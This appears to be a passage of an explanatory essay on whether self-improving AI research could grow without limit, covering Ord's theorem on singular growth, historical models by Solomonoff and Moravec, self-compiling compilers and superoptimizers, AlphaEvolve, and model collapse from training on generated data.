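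The smooth equation behaves differently because it has no rounds, so every gain starts to produce further gains at once. Starting from 1, the loop x → x + x² reaches 2 after a year if it has one round a year. If it has ten rounds, each adding a tenth of x², it reaches about 6.1. The figure keeps rising with more rounds, but becomes infinite only in the limit of infinitely many. Compounding interest more often also increases savings, but the benefit of ever finer compounding soon levels off there, while in this loop it never does.

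The result also holds without separate rounds, which matters because AI laboratories adopt better tools all the time. Ord also considers a smooth loop with a delay, in which today's speed of improvement depends on the level some fixed time T ago. Over the next stretch of length T, the speed depends only on levels the loop has already reached, all of them finite, so the level is still finite at the end of that stretch. The same argument applies to each later stretch. Any fixed delay between an improvement and its effect on research, even a short one, therefore rules out singular growth.

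### Ord's theorem

What if the rounds get shorter? Let Tₙ be the generation time of round n, and let the gain of round n be the amount by which it raises the level. Ord proves that a loop grows singularly exactly when two conditions hold:

- the generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite number;
- the gains add up to infinity.

He calls the first the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's puzzles about completing infinitely many steps in a finite time. He calls the second the boundlessness condition.

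Both conditions are necessary. If the generation times add up to infinity, the loop completes only finitely many rounds before any given date, and finitely many finite gains leave it at a finite level. If the gains have a finite total, the level can never pass the starting level plus that total, however many rounds there are. Together, the conditions are also sufficient. Suppose that the generation times add up to a finite time t∞ and the gains add up to infinity. The loop then completes infinitely many rounds before t∞, and for any finite level, some round that ends before t∞ carries the loop past it.

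Large gains can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. Ord compares two loops. In the first, round n takes 1/n of a year and multiplies the level x by 2ˣ. The times 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, … add up to infinity, so this loop is not singular. In the second, round n takes 1/n¹·⁰¹ of a year and adds only 1/n to the level. This loop is singular because its times add up to about 100.6 years, while its gains add up to infinity.

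The theorem correctly sorts loops by whether they reach infinity, but that is a poor guide to which of them would be alarming. Starting from 1, the first loop goes to 2, 8 and 2,048, and after a little over two years it reaches a number with 620 digits. The second, also starting from 1, is only at about 70 after fifty years, so anyone living through both would call the first one the explosion.

The theorem also distinguishes generation time from doubling time, which people often use to describe the pace of AI. In the loop x → x + x² with one round a year, the round from 42 to 1,806 contains more than five doublings, and the next contains nearly eleven. The average doubling time falls from about 2.2 months to 1.1 months and keeps falling towards zero, but each round still takes a year, so x is finite at every date. A doubling time that shrinks towards zero shows that growth is faster than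 exponential, but singular growth requires the rounds themselves to shrink fast enough. *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a roadmap for research on self-improving AI published in November 2026, similarly notes that larger gains in one generation don't necessarily shorten the next.

### Solomonoff, Moravec and Kurzweil

The best-known singular loop satisfies both of Ord's conditions. Suppose AI systems do the research that makes computers faster, and they run on the computers they improve. Each doubling of speed makes these systems work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the next ones take one year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on. The times add up to four years, and the gains add up to infinity because each doubling adds more speed than the last.

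Ord credits this model to Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, although the neat series is Ord's retelling. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years. He expected it to halve every two years once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. He then wrote the loop as a smooth equation. Let c be the size of the whole research community, human and artificial, with c = 1 at the start. If R measures spending on AI researchers, the two feedbacks combine into

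dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R, where A is about 0.173 per year.

When c is large, the c² term dominates, so this is in effect the power law with p = 2, and c reaches infinity in finite time with any positive spending. With R = 1, enough to buy the equivalent of the whole human community in a year at the starting price, this takes about 4½ years. It takes about 11 years with a tenth of that spending and about 21½ with a hundredth, which is less than five times as long as with R = 1.

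Solomonoff didn't expect an actual infinity. He wrote that such results usually show that the equations stop being valid near that point, and he thought the weakest assumption was that computing costs would keep falling exponentially. He predicted only that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. Yudkowsky was similarly cautious about a halving series in one of his own essays. In a 1998 mailing-list post, he called it an illustration of positive feedback and wrote that it did not describe a plausible situation, because nothing justified continuing the eighteen-month doublings for ever.

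In the halving series, each generation of machines is twice as fast as the last. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) asked whether the argument needs this much improvement, since new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect. If computers do the research and computing power grows in proportion to the world's knowledge, progress is exponential. If computing power grows as the square of knowledge, progress becomes infinite in a finite time, which Moravec had not expected.

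Suppose improvement happens in separate rounds. The first generation of machines takes a year to design the next, and the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first. The rounds then take 1, ¼, 1/9, 1/16, … of a year, which adds up to about 1.64 years for infinitely many rounds. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total time is infinite, though the loop still completes more than 12,000 rounds in the first ten years. For the total to be finite, speed must grow at least slightly faster than n·log n·log(log n)…, which has the same nested logarithms as in the smooth case.

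The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whom many people associate with the word "singularity", rejected the infinite outcome because he thought a finite world could hardly yield unlimited knowledge or computation. In a 2003 exchange with Moravec that Ord describes, he preferred the x·log x equation, which gives double-exponential growth instead, and he thought long-run data on computing already showed that pattern.

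The fact that the world is finite is a good reason to doubt that any process reaches infinity, but a weak reason to prefer x·log x, because it also rules out indefinite double-exponential growth. In the squaring example, the level passes 10¹⁰⁰ in the ninth year. Both equations must fail at some point, so the choice between them must depend on how well each fits before then.

### When the rounds can't get any shorter

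Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can shrink towards zero. Feedback loops in AI research vary widely in length. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades, while developing a better method for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) takes months. An AI system can take only seconds to redesign its own scaffold, the software that surrounds the model and organises its work. But the shortest loops cover only a small part of what makes a system better at research, and Ord expects their gains to run out quickly if nothing else improves.

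If every round takes at least some minimum time, the loop completes only finitely many rounds before any date, so growth cannot become infinite in finite time. How fast it can still grow depends on the gain per round. Growth settles into a linear trend if each round adds a fixed amount, and an exponential one if each round adds a fixed percentage. If the percentage keeps rising, growth can remain faster than exponential, as in x → x + x².

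Suppose that the level starts at 1 and doubles each round. The first round takes 12 months, and each later round takes half as long as the one before, down to a minimum of one month. The rounds then take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and one month each after that. Without the minimum, the level would become infinite after 24 months. With it, the level is 32 after 24 months and 131,072 after 36. If every round took 12 months, the level after 36 months would be 8.

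Ord uses the same mechanism to describe how an intelligence explosion might unfold. Before the explosion, human researchers drive AI progress at a roughly exponential rate. As AI takes over more of the research, the generation time falls towards machine speed and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time can't fall any further, growth settles into a new exponential, much steeper than the first. In the last phase, growth slows as capability approaches a ceiling, making the steep exponential the lower part of an S-curve.

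This sequence depends on each round improving the system by a constant factor, which Ord finds "quite plausible" but doesn't derive. If the percentage gain shrinks from round to round, capability could stall in the third phase instead of growing exponentially. The exact shapes are less certain than the general idea that a loop can accelerate sharply for a while because its rounds are getting shorter, and that this acceleration can end while capability is still far below any ceiling.

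### What can a finite record show?

Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the form of f, nobody can confirm or rule out singular growth by measuring the returns to research over a finite range. The time to infinity is an integral over all levels above the start, and any finite range contributes only a finite part of it, so whether the whole integral is finite depends on levels that nobody has measured.

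The loop with p = 2 that reaches infinity after two years passes level 1,000 about 17½ hours before the end. A second loop could follow exactly the same path up to 1,000 and then keep its percentage growth rate constant. It would then grow exponentially, doubling about every 12 hours, and never reach infinity. No one could tell the two loops apart from measurements below level 1,000. So Ord's conclusion is correct, but the distinction it concerns may have little practical importance by the time the two paths separate.

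World population is a real test of extrapolating from a growth exponent above 1. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, suggested that because people can communicate, they cooperate against natural hazards, so a larger population grows at a higher percentage rate. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The fit implies an exponent of about 2.01, with an uncertainty of roughly 0.01, and a population that becomes infinite in late 2026, give or take five and a half years. The paper's exact date, Friday 13 November 2026, was a joking reference to von Foerster's birthday.

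That day has now passed, with just over 8 billion people alive. A historian quoted in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) says the equation was fairly accurate until about 1993. For 2023 it gives about 47 billion people, nearly six times the true number. The exponent was far above 1 and the reported error was small, so better measurement of the past would not have corrected the forecast. The relationship changed because people chose to have fewer children, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs.

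The growth pattern had changed before, too. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, reanalysed the population record from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plotted one divided by the population, which falls in a straight line when p = 2, and found that a straight line fit well only from about 1700 to 2000. Growth had followed a slower curve before then, and its speed roughly quadrupled around 1700, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. Even a careful measurement of the returns in 1650 would therefore have led to underestimates of growth over the next three centuries, and measurements made in 1960 led to overestimates for the next six decades.

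Ord's theorem explains why the population could never have become infinite, however well the curve fitted. Human generations take decades and a person can have only so many children, so the population can grow only by a limited factor before any given date. This argument could have been made in 1960 without any population statistics. It suggests that evidence about the shortest possible round may be more useful than a more precise estimate of the exponent.

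Early data can also make runaway growth hard to distinguish from an exponential or an S-curve. In one version of Moravec's 1999 model, people keep doing research at a steady pace and computers add to it in proportion to their speed V. In suitable units, V follows dV/dt = V·(1 + V), the logistic equation with its minus sign changed to a plus. When computers contribute one per cent as much research as people, the growth rate is only one per cent above that of a plain exponential, while an S-curve at the corresponding point would be one per cent below it. Once computers contribute as much as people, V becomes infinite after just one doubling time of the plain exponential. Moravec called the assumption behind this version "surely too optimistic", but it shows how late the warning could come.

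Ord still counts an elasticity above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as limited evidence against it. He would also look at how the elasticity is changing, and at how quickly and how far generation times can fall. He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for correct answers.

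For most practical questions, the next few doublings matter more than whether growth eventually becomes infinite, and Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes it literally would. One of his examples is a capability measure that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If the pattern continued, growth would be faster than exponential but would not reach infinity in a finite time. After a year the measure would have risen about 310-fold, compared with about threefold at a steady 10 per cent a month. A company or government would have to respond to that rise regardless of how growth continued afterwards.

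Serious danger doesn't require acceleration, as Ord stresses at the end of his paper. Suppose that AI makes research ten times as fast and that the speed-up never increases. Progress follows the same path, but each year covers what would have taken a decade. This holds for stalling paths as well. A quadratic path that would have gone from level 1 to level 4 in a year goes to 121 instead. AI safety research, and society's ability to understand and respond to new systems, might not speed up nearly as much.

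## What do compilers and program optimizers that improve themselves show?

Compilers offer a clean test of the theory because engineers can store the whole state of the loop in a file, run another round and compare the results. A compiler translates human-readable source code into machine code that a processor can run. An *optimizing* compiler also makes the machine code faster or smaller without changing what the program does, for example by moving a calculation out of a repeated block if its result is the same every time.

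### A fixed point after two rounds

GCC, a widely used free compiler, compiles itself by default when someone builds it for their own machine. GCC's manual calls the process a three-stage bootstrap:

1. The compiler already on the computer, which may be an older version or a different product, translates GCC's source code. The result is stage 1.
2. Stage 1 translates the same source code, which gives stage 2.
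3. Stage 2 translates the same source code, which gives stage 3.

The build process then compares stages 2 and 3. According to GCC's installation guide, a mismatch normally means stage 2 compiled GCC incorrectly, a potentially serious bug.

The second and third compilers should match because a correct translation preserves meaning. If C(S) is the machine code that compiler C produces from source code S, and C₀ is the existing compiler, then C₁ = C₀(S), C₂ = C₁(S) and C₃ = C₂(S). C₁ may be slow, because the old compiler's optimizations shaped it, but C₁ and C₂ both translate programs exactly as S specifies. They therefore produce the same output from the same input, so C₁(S) = C₂(S), which means that C₂ = C₃. A fourth stage would be identical again. In terms of the contraction theorem, the step maps all correct translations of S to the same result, so the factor c is zero.

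The argument requires a deterministic compiler, one that always produces the same output from the same input. The loop may make stage 2 run faster than stage 1, because stage 2 is compiled with GCC's own optimizations. But the loop never adds new optimizations, because the list of them is part of S, and recompiling S doesn't change it.

A compiler can improve a little more when it has new information. GCC can record how often its code takes each path during a trial run, then rebuild itself to favour the common ones. In experiments with version 3.3, this made the compiler about 7 per cent faster at compiling C programs. Recording the same trial run again would produce much the same counts, so this gain also comes only once.

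Stages 2 and 3 can match even when the compiler is corrupted. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler whose machine code contains a hidden addition that it reinserts whenever it compiles its own source code. The source code looks clean, but every stage reproduces the addition, so the stages still match. The loop can therefore reach more than one fixed point, depending on the compiler it starts from.

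### Searching for the best program

An ordinary compiler applies a list of known tricks, but Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987) introduced a program that searches for the shortest code. It tries every sequence of one instruction, then every sequence of two, and so on. It runs each candidate on a few test inputs and stops at the first that gives the right answers. For a function that returns 1, 0 or −1 depending on the sign of a number, a standard compiler needed nine instructions and clever programmers needed six, but the superoptimizer found a version with four.

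Such a program could in principle search for a faster version of itself, and then use the extra speed to search further. How far would that go? If there are b choices for each instruction, there are bⁿ programs of length n. A superoptimizer that tests v programs a second for T seconds therefore reaches a length of about

n = log_b(vT).

Making the optimizer s times faster adds log_b(s) instructions to the length of program it can search. With b = 10, doubling its speed adds about 0.3 of an instruction, and it must become ten times as fast to search one instruction further.

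Suppose, generously, that each extra instruction of search length lets the superoptimizer make itself twice as fast. If a faster computer provides the first extra instruction, the superoptimizer doubles its speed, which adds 0.3 of an instruction, which adds another 0.09, and so on. This is the earlier cascade of gains with g = 0.3. It converges after a total of about 1.43 extra instructions, when the superoptimizer is about 2.7 times as fast as before. In practice it would probably stop sooner, because search length can only grow by whole instructions. For g to reach 1, each extra instruction would have to make the superoptimizer ten times as fast.

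Steady outside help, such as faster computers, turns this into a stall. If computers doubled in speed every two years for 40 years, the search would become about a million times faster but reach only six instructions further.

Massalin's own results improved more than the formula predicts from speed alone. The first version tested about 40 programs a second and could find programs of up to three instructions in a reasonable time. With a quicker test, the superoptimizer checked 50,000 a second and produced 12-instruction programs in several hours. With b = 10, the extra speed explains only about three of the nine added instructions. Much of the rest probably came from having fewer programs to test. Massalin excluded sequences that no optimal program could contain and limited the search to between 10 and 15 types of instruction. At 50,000 programs a second, reaching length 12 in several hours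 implies an effective b of between five and six. Narrowing the search helped more than the extra speed, and a person worked out how to narrow it.

Exhaustive search still works only for very short programs. GNU's later superoptimizer had a practical limit of about five instructions on most machines, and its longest result, a seven-instruction sequence, took several weeks to find.

In *Stochastic Superoptimization*, Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012) gave up the guarantee of finding the best program. Their system, STOKE, makes random changes to a program and scores each version on correctness and speed. It always keeps an improvement and sometimes keeps a worse version, so that the search doesn't get stuck. On a multiplication routine from the OpenSSL encryption library, STOKE found an 11-instruction version that ran 1.6 times as fast as GCC's fully optimized code and slightly faster than an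 expert's handwritten code. It replaced four multiplications with a single instruction. With nearly 400 types of instruction to choose from, an exhaustive search of 11-instruction programs would involve at least 4 × 10²⁸ candidates.

So the bⁿ formula limits exhaustive search, but a cleverer search can do much better. *Learning to superoptimize programs* (2016) trained STOKE to propose better changes. But no search can improve on the fastest equivalent program, and Schkufza and colleagues believe that STOKE had already found it for the OpenSSL routine. STOKE also handles only code without loops, so it could speed up fragments of its own code but not its search procedure as a whole.

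### Yudkowsky, EURISKO and Chiang

In a 2008 post, *Recursion, Magic*, Yudkowsky used optimizing compilers as an example of a self-improvement loop that stalls, because the improvements a compiler makes to itself "do not improve its ability to improve itself". He considered one exception, a compiler that runs out of time before it has tried every optimization. If it makes itself 20 per cent faster, it can do 20 per cent more optimizing in the same time, which raises the total gain to 24 per cent. The next round raises it to 24.8 per cent, and further rounds bring it closer to 25 per cent. This assumes that twice the search finds twice the improvement, which Yudkowsky called unrealistic. With the logarithmic returns of exhaustive search, the later gains would be even smaller.

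His second example, EURISKO, was closer to a self-improving AI. Douglas Lenat built it in the 1980s out of heuristics, or rules of thumb, for tasks such as designing fleets for the war game Traveller. Some of the heuristics could modify other heuristics, including themselves. EURISKO began with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to "investigate cases close to extremes". It became Traveller champion without having played a person. But its progress then gradually stopped, even though Lenat helped by removing bad heuristics. Yudkowsky argues that it stopped because each improvement led to too few further ones, which in the cascade model means that g was below 1.

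EURISKO is weak evidence for general claims about self-improvement. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009) reported that nobody was known to have confirmed Lenat's results almost three decades later. The post suggested a possible "Clever Hans" effect, named after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from people. If Lenat's interventions produced much of EURISKO's success, its results are little evidence of how a program improves on its own.

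Yudkowsky thought that a self-improving machine might still improve abruptly if it had insight, by which he meant the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. He thought EURISKO lacked it. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang used compilers to argue the opposite in his New Yorker essay *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (2021). He wrote that an intelligence explosion implies "essentially no limit" to optimization (quoted in The Mac Observer's *The Singularity*), and he doubted that anyone could keep optimizing a system for every possible situation at once.

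That last claim is too strong. The explosion Ord describes ends at a ceiling, so it only needs the ceiling to be far away. *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, a blog post replying to Chiang, accepts the comparison with compilers but says he misinterprets it. It also argues that AI models can use as much computing power as people give them.

The compiler loop settles because nobody changes S. An AI system that does the work of a compiler researcher could move the fixed point by rewriting S and inventing new optimizations. AI research also has more freedom than compiling. A compiler must preserve what a program does, which limits its gains, whereas a better AI model is meant to give different and better answers.

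The reply is correct about the fixed point, and AI systems can already write the source code. *‘algorithm’ directory*, a list of links on the writer Gwern's website, includes a 2026 report by Carlini on a team of Claude agents that built a C compiler with little supervision. But a loop that keeps changing the compiler can still stall, depending on how quickly new optimizations arrive and how much each one adds.

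### Decades of rewriting the source code

Human engineers have been free to rewrite compilers since the 1950s, so progress in compilers is a first test of the reply. In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting proposed, partly in jest, that advances in compilers double the speed of programs every 18 years. He reasoned that optimization makes a typical program about four times as fast and that this had taken about 36 years of research.

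*On Proebsting's Law* (Scott, 2001) tested the figure of four by comparing the speed of optimized and unoptimized versions of standard benchmark programs. The ratio averaged 3.3 for programs that mainly use whole numbers and 8.1 for scientific programs. Scott put hardware improvements at 60 per cent a year over the same period.

*Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers* (2018) calls this kind of comparison "obvious but wrong" as a test of Proebsting's law. One problem, which Scott acknowledged, is that modern compilers use some good techniques even with optimization switched off. A fairer test is to compile the same program with an old compiler and a new one. A blog post, also called *On Proebsting's Law* (2022), did this with versions from 2010 and 2020 of LLVM, another widely used compiler system.

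| Comparison | Speed-up of compiled programs | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Proebsting's estimate | 4 times in 36 years | 4% |
| Scott, whole-number programs | 3.3 times in 45 years | about 3% |
| Scott, scientific programs | 8.1 times in 45 years | about 5% |
| LLVM, 2010 to 2020 | 10–20% in 10 years | 1–2% |

At the rate of improvement in the LLVM test, programs would double in speed about every 50 years. The test covered only one library, which its programmers had already tuned carefully, and the post's author warns against reading too much into the result.

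Compile time also matters for a self-improvement loop. The 2020 version of LLVM took more than twice as long as the 2010 version to compile code at the higher optimization settings. *Multi-Language Benchmark Generation via L-Systems* (2025) found that compile times rose by about 42 per cent between GCC 5 and GCC 14, released nine years apart. If LLVM compiles itself and becomes 20 per cent faster, but has twice as much work to do, the next round takes longer than the last.

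Newer results are uneven. *Performance Regression in LLVM* compared seven versions of LLVM's Clang compiler and found that several programs ran slower when compiled with recent versions. When the technology site ServeTheHome tested LLVM 22 in May 2026, most benchmark programs gained little, but a few ran more than twice as fast. Compiler developers evidently still find good new optimizations, though these help only some programs.

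This record shows that the freedom to rewrite the source code doesn't guarantee fast progress. The record is weaker evidence about AI, because faster compiled code did little to make compiler engineers better at their jobs. Companies also had less reason to pay for better compilers while hardware was improving so much faster. A closer test would be a loop in which the programmer is a product of the code it improves.

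### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced such a system, which uses Gemini, Google's family of AI models, to improve programs. A person supplies a problem description, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs and scores each candidate. Gemini proposes changes, the evaluator scores the resulting programs, and a database stores the promising ones for use in later prompts. The system's white paper, *AlphaEvolve*, describes this as a form of superoptimization. It differs from STOKE mainly in that a model with broad knowledge of programming proposes the changes.

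AlphaEvolve can find optimizations that compilers miss. Google DeepMind gave it compiler-generated code for FlashAttention, a routine at the core of many AI models. The compiler had already optimized the code heavily, but AlphaEvolve made the routine 32 per cent faster. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best general method, which dates from 1969. No compiler would have made that change, because it requires a new algorithm.

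AlphaEvolve also worked on the code that trains Gemini. Unlike the agents that edit their own code, it did not change its own program. Much of the training consists of multiplying large matrices, which the software divides into smaller blocks. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing the block size, and the multiplication routine, or *kernel*, ran 23 per cent faster on average than with the rule experts had designed. This cut Gemini's overall training time by 1 per cent.

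The two figures differ so much because the kernel accounts for only part of the training time. Let f be that part. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 1/1.23 of its former time, so the total saving is

f × (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 0.19f.

A 1 per cent saving in training time implies that the kernel accounted for about 5 per cent of that time, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5 per cent. Google DeepMind would need about 69 separate improvements of 1 per cent each to halve training time.

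If training Gemini 1 per cent faster made the next version of AlphaEvolve 1 per cent better at finding savings, that version would save 1.01 per cent instead of 1 per cent. By the same arithmetic as in Yudkowsky's compiler example, all further rounds together would add almost nothing. The g of this feedback would be about 0.01.

The estimate covers only one route, and others may matter more. AlphaEvolve's improved scheduling rule recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources worldwide. AlphaEvolve also shortened one part of the round by cutting the time needed to optimize the kernel from several months of engineering to a few days of automated experiments. Better models help too, since AlphaEvolve did worse in a matrix multiplication experiment when it had only a single small model to work with. The white paper suggests training future models on what AlphaEvolve finds, which would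 make the feedback more direct, but it describes the gains so far as "moderate" and says that the feedback loops take months.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that by May 2026 the system had become a regular tool for designing the company's AI chips. In two days, it had found better rules for managing a cache (a small store of data that a computer can reach quickly), a task that had previously taken people months. It had also suggested compiler optimizations that cut software's storage space by nearly 9 per cent. The reply to Chiang is therefore right that AI can add new optimizations to a compiler. But the update gave no new figure for Gemini's training time, so it doesn't show whether the savings in training were growing from one round to the next.

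Some outside users gained far more than 1 per cent. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) reports that the payments company Klarna doubled the speed of one of its largest training pipelines after AlphaEvolve tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks. Klarna's code may have had more room for improvement than Google's, which specialists had already tuned. If so, Klarna's next round should bring a smaller gain.

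Other developers can now build similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source counterpart, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

People still set up each search. Users of the commercial version of AlphaEvolve must supply the starting program and the evaluator, and a project to speed up encryption software on Google's chips, *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), also began with an expert's instructions. The setup can take much longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with AlphaEvolve, found that they spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting how they scored candidates before the system produced valid solutions. In such cases, even an instantaneous search would shorten the round only slightly. Similar bottlenecks could limit AI research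 as a whole.

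## What happens when AI models learn from their own output or rewrite their own code?

AlphaEvolve searches for better programs without changing the model that proposes them. A more direct loop trains each new model on text or images that the previous one produced. If nobody checks that output, the models usually get worse. Checking it can make them improve instead, although the gains tend to shrink with each round. Other systems keep the model fixed and have it rewrite the software around it.

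### Copies of copies

A generative model learns from examples and then produces new ones like them. In a very simple case, the examples are people's heights and the model is a bell curve with an average and a spread. The first round fits the curve to real heights. Each later round draws n heights from the latest curve and fits a new curve to those alone. A small sample tends to miss the extremes, so on average the new curve is slightly too narrow, and the next round draws its heights from that narrower curve.

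In *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023), Bertrand, Bose and colleagues proved that the expected spread shrinks by at least a fixed factor each round and so goes to zero. It halves about every 275 rounds with 100 draws a round, and about every 25 rounds with ten. This loop converges, but to a useless fixed point where the model gives the same output every time.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this decline "model collapse". Rare things disappear first. A word that makes up one in every thousand words has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from a sample of a thousand. A model that simply copied the frequencies in that sample would never use the word again, and no later round could bring it back.

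They tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, which they first trained further on Wikipedia text. The model wrote a continuation of every passage in the training set, and they trained the next generation on these continuations. Later generations still learned part of the task, but they predicted real text less well. Their writing also drifted off topic. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the original model continued with church architecture, the first generation placed a St Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires, and the fifth wrote about something translated into more than 100 languages. When each generation's training data also included a random 10 per cent of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

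### Real data can hold the loop in place

Bertrand and colleagues worked out when a mixture of real and generated data keeps the loop stable. In each round, the model trains on all the original examples plus λ times as many generated ones. If the model only has to estimate an average, its new estimate is a weighted mean of the real average and its previous estimate. The real data therefore make each round a contraction, which multiplies the remaining error by λ/(1 + λ). With equal amounts of real and generated data, λ is 1 and the error halves every round.

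Their theorem extends this to much more complex models, under stricter conditions. The first model must already be close to the best one available, because the result is local, like the slope test. The share of generated data must also be small enough. If the model is flexible enough to match the real data exactly, their bound on the slope is λ/(1 − λ), which is below 1 when there are more than two real examples for each generated one. With finite samples, each round adds new error, so the loop stays near the fixed point without settling on it.

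These conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary. In experiments with an image generator, retraining on a standard set of small photographs stayed stable even with equal numbers of real and generated images. On pictures of faces, it was stable only with fewer than half as many generated images as real ones. Training on generated images alone failed in both cases.

The fixed point is the model that best fits the real data. If a loop starts with that model, training on its own output does not improve it, so the theorem shows how retraining can avoid harm but not how it can improve a model.

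Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, questioned an assumption behind many of the pessimistic results, which was that each round throws away the earlier data. On the internet, new text mostly joins the old. They compared the two cases for linear regression, where the model fits a straight-line relationship and the error has an exact formula. If generated data replace everything, the error after n rounds is n times the error after the first. If all the data accumulate, it is

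1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times the first error, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The reason is that round i supplies only 1/i of the data by the time it is used, so its noise moves the estimate by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much squared error.

Accumulation also gives later models more data, which might explain the difference by itself. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore included a case in which the training set grows at the same rate but contains only output from the latest model. The table shows the error in each case as a multiple of the error after the first round.

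| Rounds | Replace everything | Replace, with a growing data set | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | about 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | about 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | about 7.5 | 1.64 |

Training on more data slows the decline, but the error stays bounded only if the old data are kept. Small language models trained on children's stories followed the same pattern: their error rose when generated stories replaced the originals, and stayed level or fell when generated stories were added to them. The original "real" stories were themselves written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Keeping the old data helped less with an image model trained on photographs of faces. Its error still rose slowly, and its pictures lost details such as glasses.

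### What changed in 2025 and 2026

*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that a model trained on accumulated data ends up worse than one trained only on real data, even when its error stays bounded. In the paper's regression example, the error penalty approaches 64 per cent.

*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a more pessimistic result by Dohmatob and colleagues, who found that collapse persists even when real and generated data are mixed. According to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), the problem is that even a tiny share of generated data can stop a larger training set from producing a better model. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use "collapse" for an error that grows without limit. Both results can be true, because an error can stay bounded without falling.

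A 2026 theorem covers a more realistic case, in which new real data keep arriving. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, assume that every round adds a fixed amount of real data and a fixed amount of output from the latest model, and that training uses everything collected so far. The model then converges to the true distribution. After t rounds its error is at most proportional to

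t^(−min(p, α)),

where α is the real share of the new data and p describes how fast the same kind of model learns from purely real data (here p is not the growth exponent of earlier sections).

For many simple estimates p is 0.5, which means that halving the error takes four times as much data. If more than half of the new data are real, the theorem guarantees the same rate as with no generated data. If only a tenth are real, the guaranteed rate is so slow that halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many rounds. The loop still converges to the right answer in theory, but it may do so too slowly to be useful.

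The theorem also shows that the real data determine what the model converges to. If the data come from a source with a fixed bias, the model converges to that bias, but it can recover from its early mistakes if the people collecting the data gradually correct the bias.

Filtering is the usual practical defence. In *Language Generation with Replay*, Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026) used a theory of language learning to study when filtering works if a model's old outputs keep reappearing among its examples. Their positive results rely on methods similar to those developers already use, including data cleaning, watermarks and output filters, but they also found cases where these methods fail.

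Training on generated data ruins future models when developers discard the real data and use generated data without selecting it. The early warning that it must always do so was too broad. But in the stable cases, all the new information comes from outside the loop, as fresh real-world data.

### Why selecting can add what copying can't

Suppose a model answers 60 per cent of a set of questions correctly. If the next model learns from all these answers, it will at best be equally good. But if the first model checks its answers and accepts 90 per cent of the correct ones and 30 per cent of the wrong ones, it keeps 54 correct and 12 wrong answers out of every 100. The new training data are then 82 per cent correct, and a model that learns to imitate them could score 82 per cent without any new outside information.

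The extra 22 points come from knowledge that the model could use to judge answers but didn't use to write them. This is plausible wherever checking an answer is easier than producing one. Solving a sudoku, for example, may take a long search, while checking a completed grid only requires looking for repeated numbers.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the difference the *generation-verification gap*. They define it as the change in the average score of a model's outputs after the model filters or reweights them by its own judgement. In the example, the gap is 22 points. If the checker is no better than chance, selection doesn't raise the average score, so the gap is zero.

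"Mind the Gap" measures how much a model's answers improve when it filters them using its own checks, a quantity called the generation-verification gap, in several families of open models from 2023 and 2024. The smallest models had no useful gap on school mathematics problems. With some checking methods, the gap as a share of the remaining room for improvement rose steadily with pretraining compute. On factual questions the gap was below one percentage point at every size tested, probably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise it either.

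Most models struggled even with sudoku. Alibaba's Qwen-2 model with 72 billion parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) solved only 9 per cent of 4 × 4 puzzles, but selecting answers by its own judgement raised this to 26 per cent. The versions with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained nothing, which shows that checking an answer can be easier than finding one in principle but not for a particular model.

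### The gap closes

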